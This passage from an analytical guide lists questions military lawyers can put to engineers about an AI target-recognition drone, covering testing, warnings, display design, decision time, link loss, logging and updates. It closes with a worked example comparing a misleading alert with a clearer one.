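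*5. Under what conditions did engineers test it?* The tests need to resemble the normal use that a legal review considers. Letendre asks how scientists tested the system's levels of autonomy, and describes ALFUS, an American framework that offers a way to judge the answer. ALFUS rates an unmanned system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its surroundings and its independence from people.

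The drone may have found parked pickups on an empty desert road while an engineer watched every flag. That is an easy test, and poor evidence of how the drone will perform in a crowded town at dusk with one busy operator. A good answer is a table showing the number of trials and errors in each set of conditions, with blanks where nobody has tested. A total such as 10,000 flight hours is evasive, because the drone may have had nothing to find in most of those hours.

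*6. How does the system signal that it is outside them?* An operator who doesn't know that conditions have changed has no reason to doubt the next flag. One NASA requirement in the taxonomy would have decision aids notify the operator when a situation "is beyond the aid's capability". Letendre similarly asks whether the system detects changes in the battlefield or relies on the operator to report them.

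A good answer includes what sets off the warning, such as low light or a vehicle type missing from the training pictures. It also includes results from trials in which engineers deliberately took the drone beyond its limits, including the numbers of missed and needless warnings. The lawyer can also ask how the warning reaches someone who is looking at another vehicle. US aviation rules require cockpit warnings to use at least two senses, for example through a light and a sound. Tests on aerial images have shown that the score often doesn't fall far enough in bad conditions, which the lawyer can raise if the supplier says that it will simply fall.

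### The decision

*7. Which inferences does the system leave to the person?* Someone has to make each judgement the law requires. This is Letendre's last question. The taxonomy includes a similar requirement from an American aviation standard, that a system should indicate whether the person or the machine is to perform a task at a given time. For the drone, a good answer might be that the software decides whether the object looks like a gun, and the operator decides whether the pickup belongs to the enemy, whether its crew are surrendering, and whether the expected harm to people nearby would be excessive.

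Engineers will probably evade the lawyer's questions by saying that "a human makes the final decision." That is probably true, but it doesn't identify any of the judgements the operator has to make. The lawyer can go through those judgements one at a time and ask what on the screen would help with each. For example, if nothing on the screen helps to show whose pickup truck it is, the operator will be guessing.

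*8. What does the display hide or summarise?* The display affects what information counts as reasonably available, so its design is partly a legal matter. A list of what the system does not show the operator is more useful than an answer to Letendre's question about what it shares. For one alert, engineers can list everything the drone has stored about the pickup and mark each item as visible at once, available on request or unavailable. The second most likely label and the labels from the previous ten minutes will often be unavailable.

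If a supplier says that the operator has access to all the data, the lawyer should ask a trained operator to find a particular item during a simulated alert, and time the search. Access alone is not enough, because the crew of the Vincennes had access to the airliner's altitude through Aegis and still shot it down.

*9. How long does the person have to decide, and how many cases must they handle at once?* The time allowed limits what an operator can feasibly do, so whoever sets a short limit is partly responsible for what the operator misses. A good answer compares the time available with the time trained operators needed on a busy day. The slowest tenth of their decisions matter more than the average.

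If the supplier says that the operator can take as long as necessary, the lawyer should ask what happens to alerts that arrive during a check. If alerts arrive at random, at an average of 12 an hour, and each takes three minutes to check, the operator is busy for an average of 36 minutes an hour. But the chance that at least one more alert arrives during any given check is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent.

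Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement. This would stop a force from shortening the window whenever it wanted to strike faster. A single minimum would be hard to choose because a ship facing a missile could be destroyed in the time it takes to check a pickup truck. Separate minimums for each kind of weapon and target would work better.

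### Failure

*10. What does the operator see when the link drops?* An operator who loses the link to the weapon can't cancel an attack and may mistake a frozen picture for a live one. A good answer is that the screen greys out the last image and shows its age and what the drone will do next, which should be to hold fire and circle or return. If the missile is already in flight, the operator needs to know whether anyone can still divert it.

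Mavridou and colleagues add that a robot should report the type and severity of a failure, since a general fault message doesn't help anyone choose a response. They also want requirements to specify who stabilises the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what to do next. A link that is 99.9 per cent reliable, a figure suppliers often quote, can still be down for 43 seconds in a 12-hour patrol, and an enemy will try to jam it when the operator most needs it.

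*11. What does the system record?* Commanders have a duty to prevent and punish violations, which they can't do if nobody can reconstruct the attack. A NASA requirement in the taxonomy partly covers this by having systems record operational and performance data and make it available to the crew and ground staff. "Full telemetry" is an incomplete answer because it records the machine and can omit what the operator was looking at. The Aegis tapes, for example, did not show what Rogers had selected on his display.

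For the drone, a good answer includes a copy of the operator's screen, the time of each action, and what someone later found out about each pickup, whether the operator approved or rejected it.

*12. Which updates trigger a new review?* Only a material change requires a new review, so the army needs to decide in advance which changes are material. A good answer is a written list that includes retraining the software, lowering the score at which it flags a pickup, adding a database and changing the alert's layout. It also names who decides in doubtful cases. Even a change that the supplier calls "only a software patch" can double the number of false alarms.

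Letendre asks how people can check whether a system has learned the right lessons. One way is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look at every pickup that the two classify differently. An update that improves the overall score may still make the drone worse at recognising farm vehicles.

### What to request, and where the questions come from

Engineers should answer each question with a document or a demonstration. The questions marked "new" come from the accidents, strikes and experiments rather than an existing list. None of the twelve comes from the questions Hathaway and colleagues wrote for Congress.

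| Subject | What to request | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What it can't sense | Recordings of an ambulance, a surrendering crew and a covered load as the operator would see them | Letendre, turned round |
| 2. Databases and age | A list of databases and their owners, with the oldest tenth of the entries | New |
| 3. Contrary reports | A timed log of a test report, from entry to the operator's screen | New |
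| 4. Meaning of the score | Confirmed results for each range of scores, with the number checked | New |
| 5. Tested conditions | The full test grid, including the blanks | Letendre, extended |
| 6. Warning of its limits | Missed and needless warnings in trials beyond those limits | Mavridou and colleagues; Letendre |
| 7. Inferences left to people | A table assigning each judgement to the software or a named role | Letendre; Mavridou and colleagues |
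| 8. What the display hides | The stored data for one alert, beside a picture of the screen | Letendre, turned round |
| 9. Time and number of cases | Decision times and mistakes of trained operators at the busiest expected rate | New |
| 10. Loss of the link | A video of the screen while engineers cut the link | Mavridou and colleagues |
| 11. Records | A replay of one past alert, made from the log alone | Mavridou and colleagues, extended |
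| 12. Updates | The policy on changes, and results before and after the last one | New, with a check from Letendre |

### Two alerts about the same pickup

At dusk, the drone's software flags a pickup outside a house. An operator might see this:

> HOSTILE VEHICLE. Confidence 94%. Attack? 30 seconds left.

The 94 per cent could be a genuine result from daylight tests in which half the pickups had guns, but the operator can't know that and has nothing to compare the figure with. The word "hostile" also presents as fact something the software never assessed, since it only checked for the shape of a gun. An operator who trusts the system will probably approve the attack.

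If the lawyer's questions had led the engineers to redesign the alert, it might look like this:

> The pickup has a long object in the back that may be a heavy gun but could also be pipes or a ladder. Of 25 pickups flagged at dusk last month, 3 had a gun. The thermal image is 40 seconds old, and it is too dark to read the number plate. The load is partly covered, and the system has not been tested on covered loads. Five people are nearby, two of whom arrived in the last four minutes. A foot patrol reported roof repairs at this house at 16:10 (open report). There are no friendly forces within 9 kilometres. The drone can watch for 25 more minutes.

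The second alert gives the operator a reason to wait and open the patrol's report, call the patrol, or fly the drone round to see the load from the other side. If the new view shows a ladder, the operator dismisses the flag. If it shows a barrel on a mount, the operator still has to find out whose gun it is and consider the five people nearby, but has better evidence for both.

The line about last month probably matters most. If the same proportion held, an operator who approved 25 alerts like this one would hit three armed pickups and 22 others. Twenty-five cases is a small sample, so the true share with guns could plausibly be as high as 31 per cent, but even then most of the attacks would be mistakes.

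The line about new arrivals follows CNA's suggestion that software watch for people entering the target area, because forces can fixate on the target and miss them. CNA also suggested comparing the latest picture with the one staff used to estimate civilian harm. In the drone example, this could reveal that a market stall had opened beside the house since the morning.

Pipes and ladders are worth mentioning because people in war zones load vehicles for ordinary reasons, and from above, supplies can look much like weapons. Just Security describes a family who were fleeing southern Lebanon in November 2023 and stopped to load supplies into one of their cars. After they drove on, an Israeli missile hit that car and killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters.

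The better alert is about 90 words long, so reading it takes over 20 seconds, most of the time that the first alert allowed. That is acceptable for a parked pickup far from any friendly forces. If the pickup were firing at a convoy, the operator would need only the first line, the information about people nearby and the time left. Waiting also carries a risk, because if the pickup does carry a gun, its crew may drive away and kill someone the next day.

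Operators also might not use the extra lines well, since fuller displays have sometimes made people more inclined to agree with a machine. The army could test this before buying the drone by showing the same recordings to two groups of operators, each with a different alert. If the group with the longer alert approved attacks on just as many ladders as the other group, the engineers would have to redesign the alert.

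### When engineers don't know or can't say

Engineers can answer these twelve questions without fully understanding the neural network. The questions cover what goes into the system, how it did in tests, what the screen shows and how long people have, all of which someone can list or measure. None requires an explanation of why the network gave a particular pickup a particular score.

Engineers may not know how the drone performs at dusk because nobody has measured it. Saying so is more useful than a confident evasion, because the lawyer can then approve the drone for daylight only until test results are available. An army that bought the drone mainly for use at night may resist that limit, which is a reason to ask the question early.

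No single engineer knows all the answers. The person who trained the detector may not know how old the number plate records are, and the staff who maintain the database may never have seen the operator's screen. At Minab, the failure lay between two systems, and an engineer responsible for either one could truthfully have said that their system worked. The lawyer should therefore also invite whoever maintains the database and at least one person who will operate the drone. An independent engineer would help too, since few lawyers can tell a sound test from one that makes a system look better than it is.

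Secrecy is the other objection. Backstrom and Henderson admitted that it would hinder lawyers, but they also advised turning legal concerns into testable requirements. This avoids much of the problem, because a lawyer can check whether the drone meets a requirement without reading its code. For example, the contract could require that the drone flag no more than one in a hundred unarmed pickups at dusk. The army could then test the drone on army recordings that the manufacturer has never seen.

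Testing from outside may not reveal that the training pictures came from another country, or that the software does badly on a vehicle nobody thought to test it on. Some results also have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew that the drone couldn't see under tarpaulins could use them to hide. That justifies keeping the results from the public, but not from a military lawyer with a security clearance. If a manufacturer won't allow even the tests, the lawyer has no basis for telling a commander that the operator's information is reliable, and should not approve the drone for attacks that depend on it.
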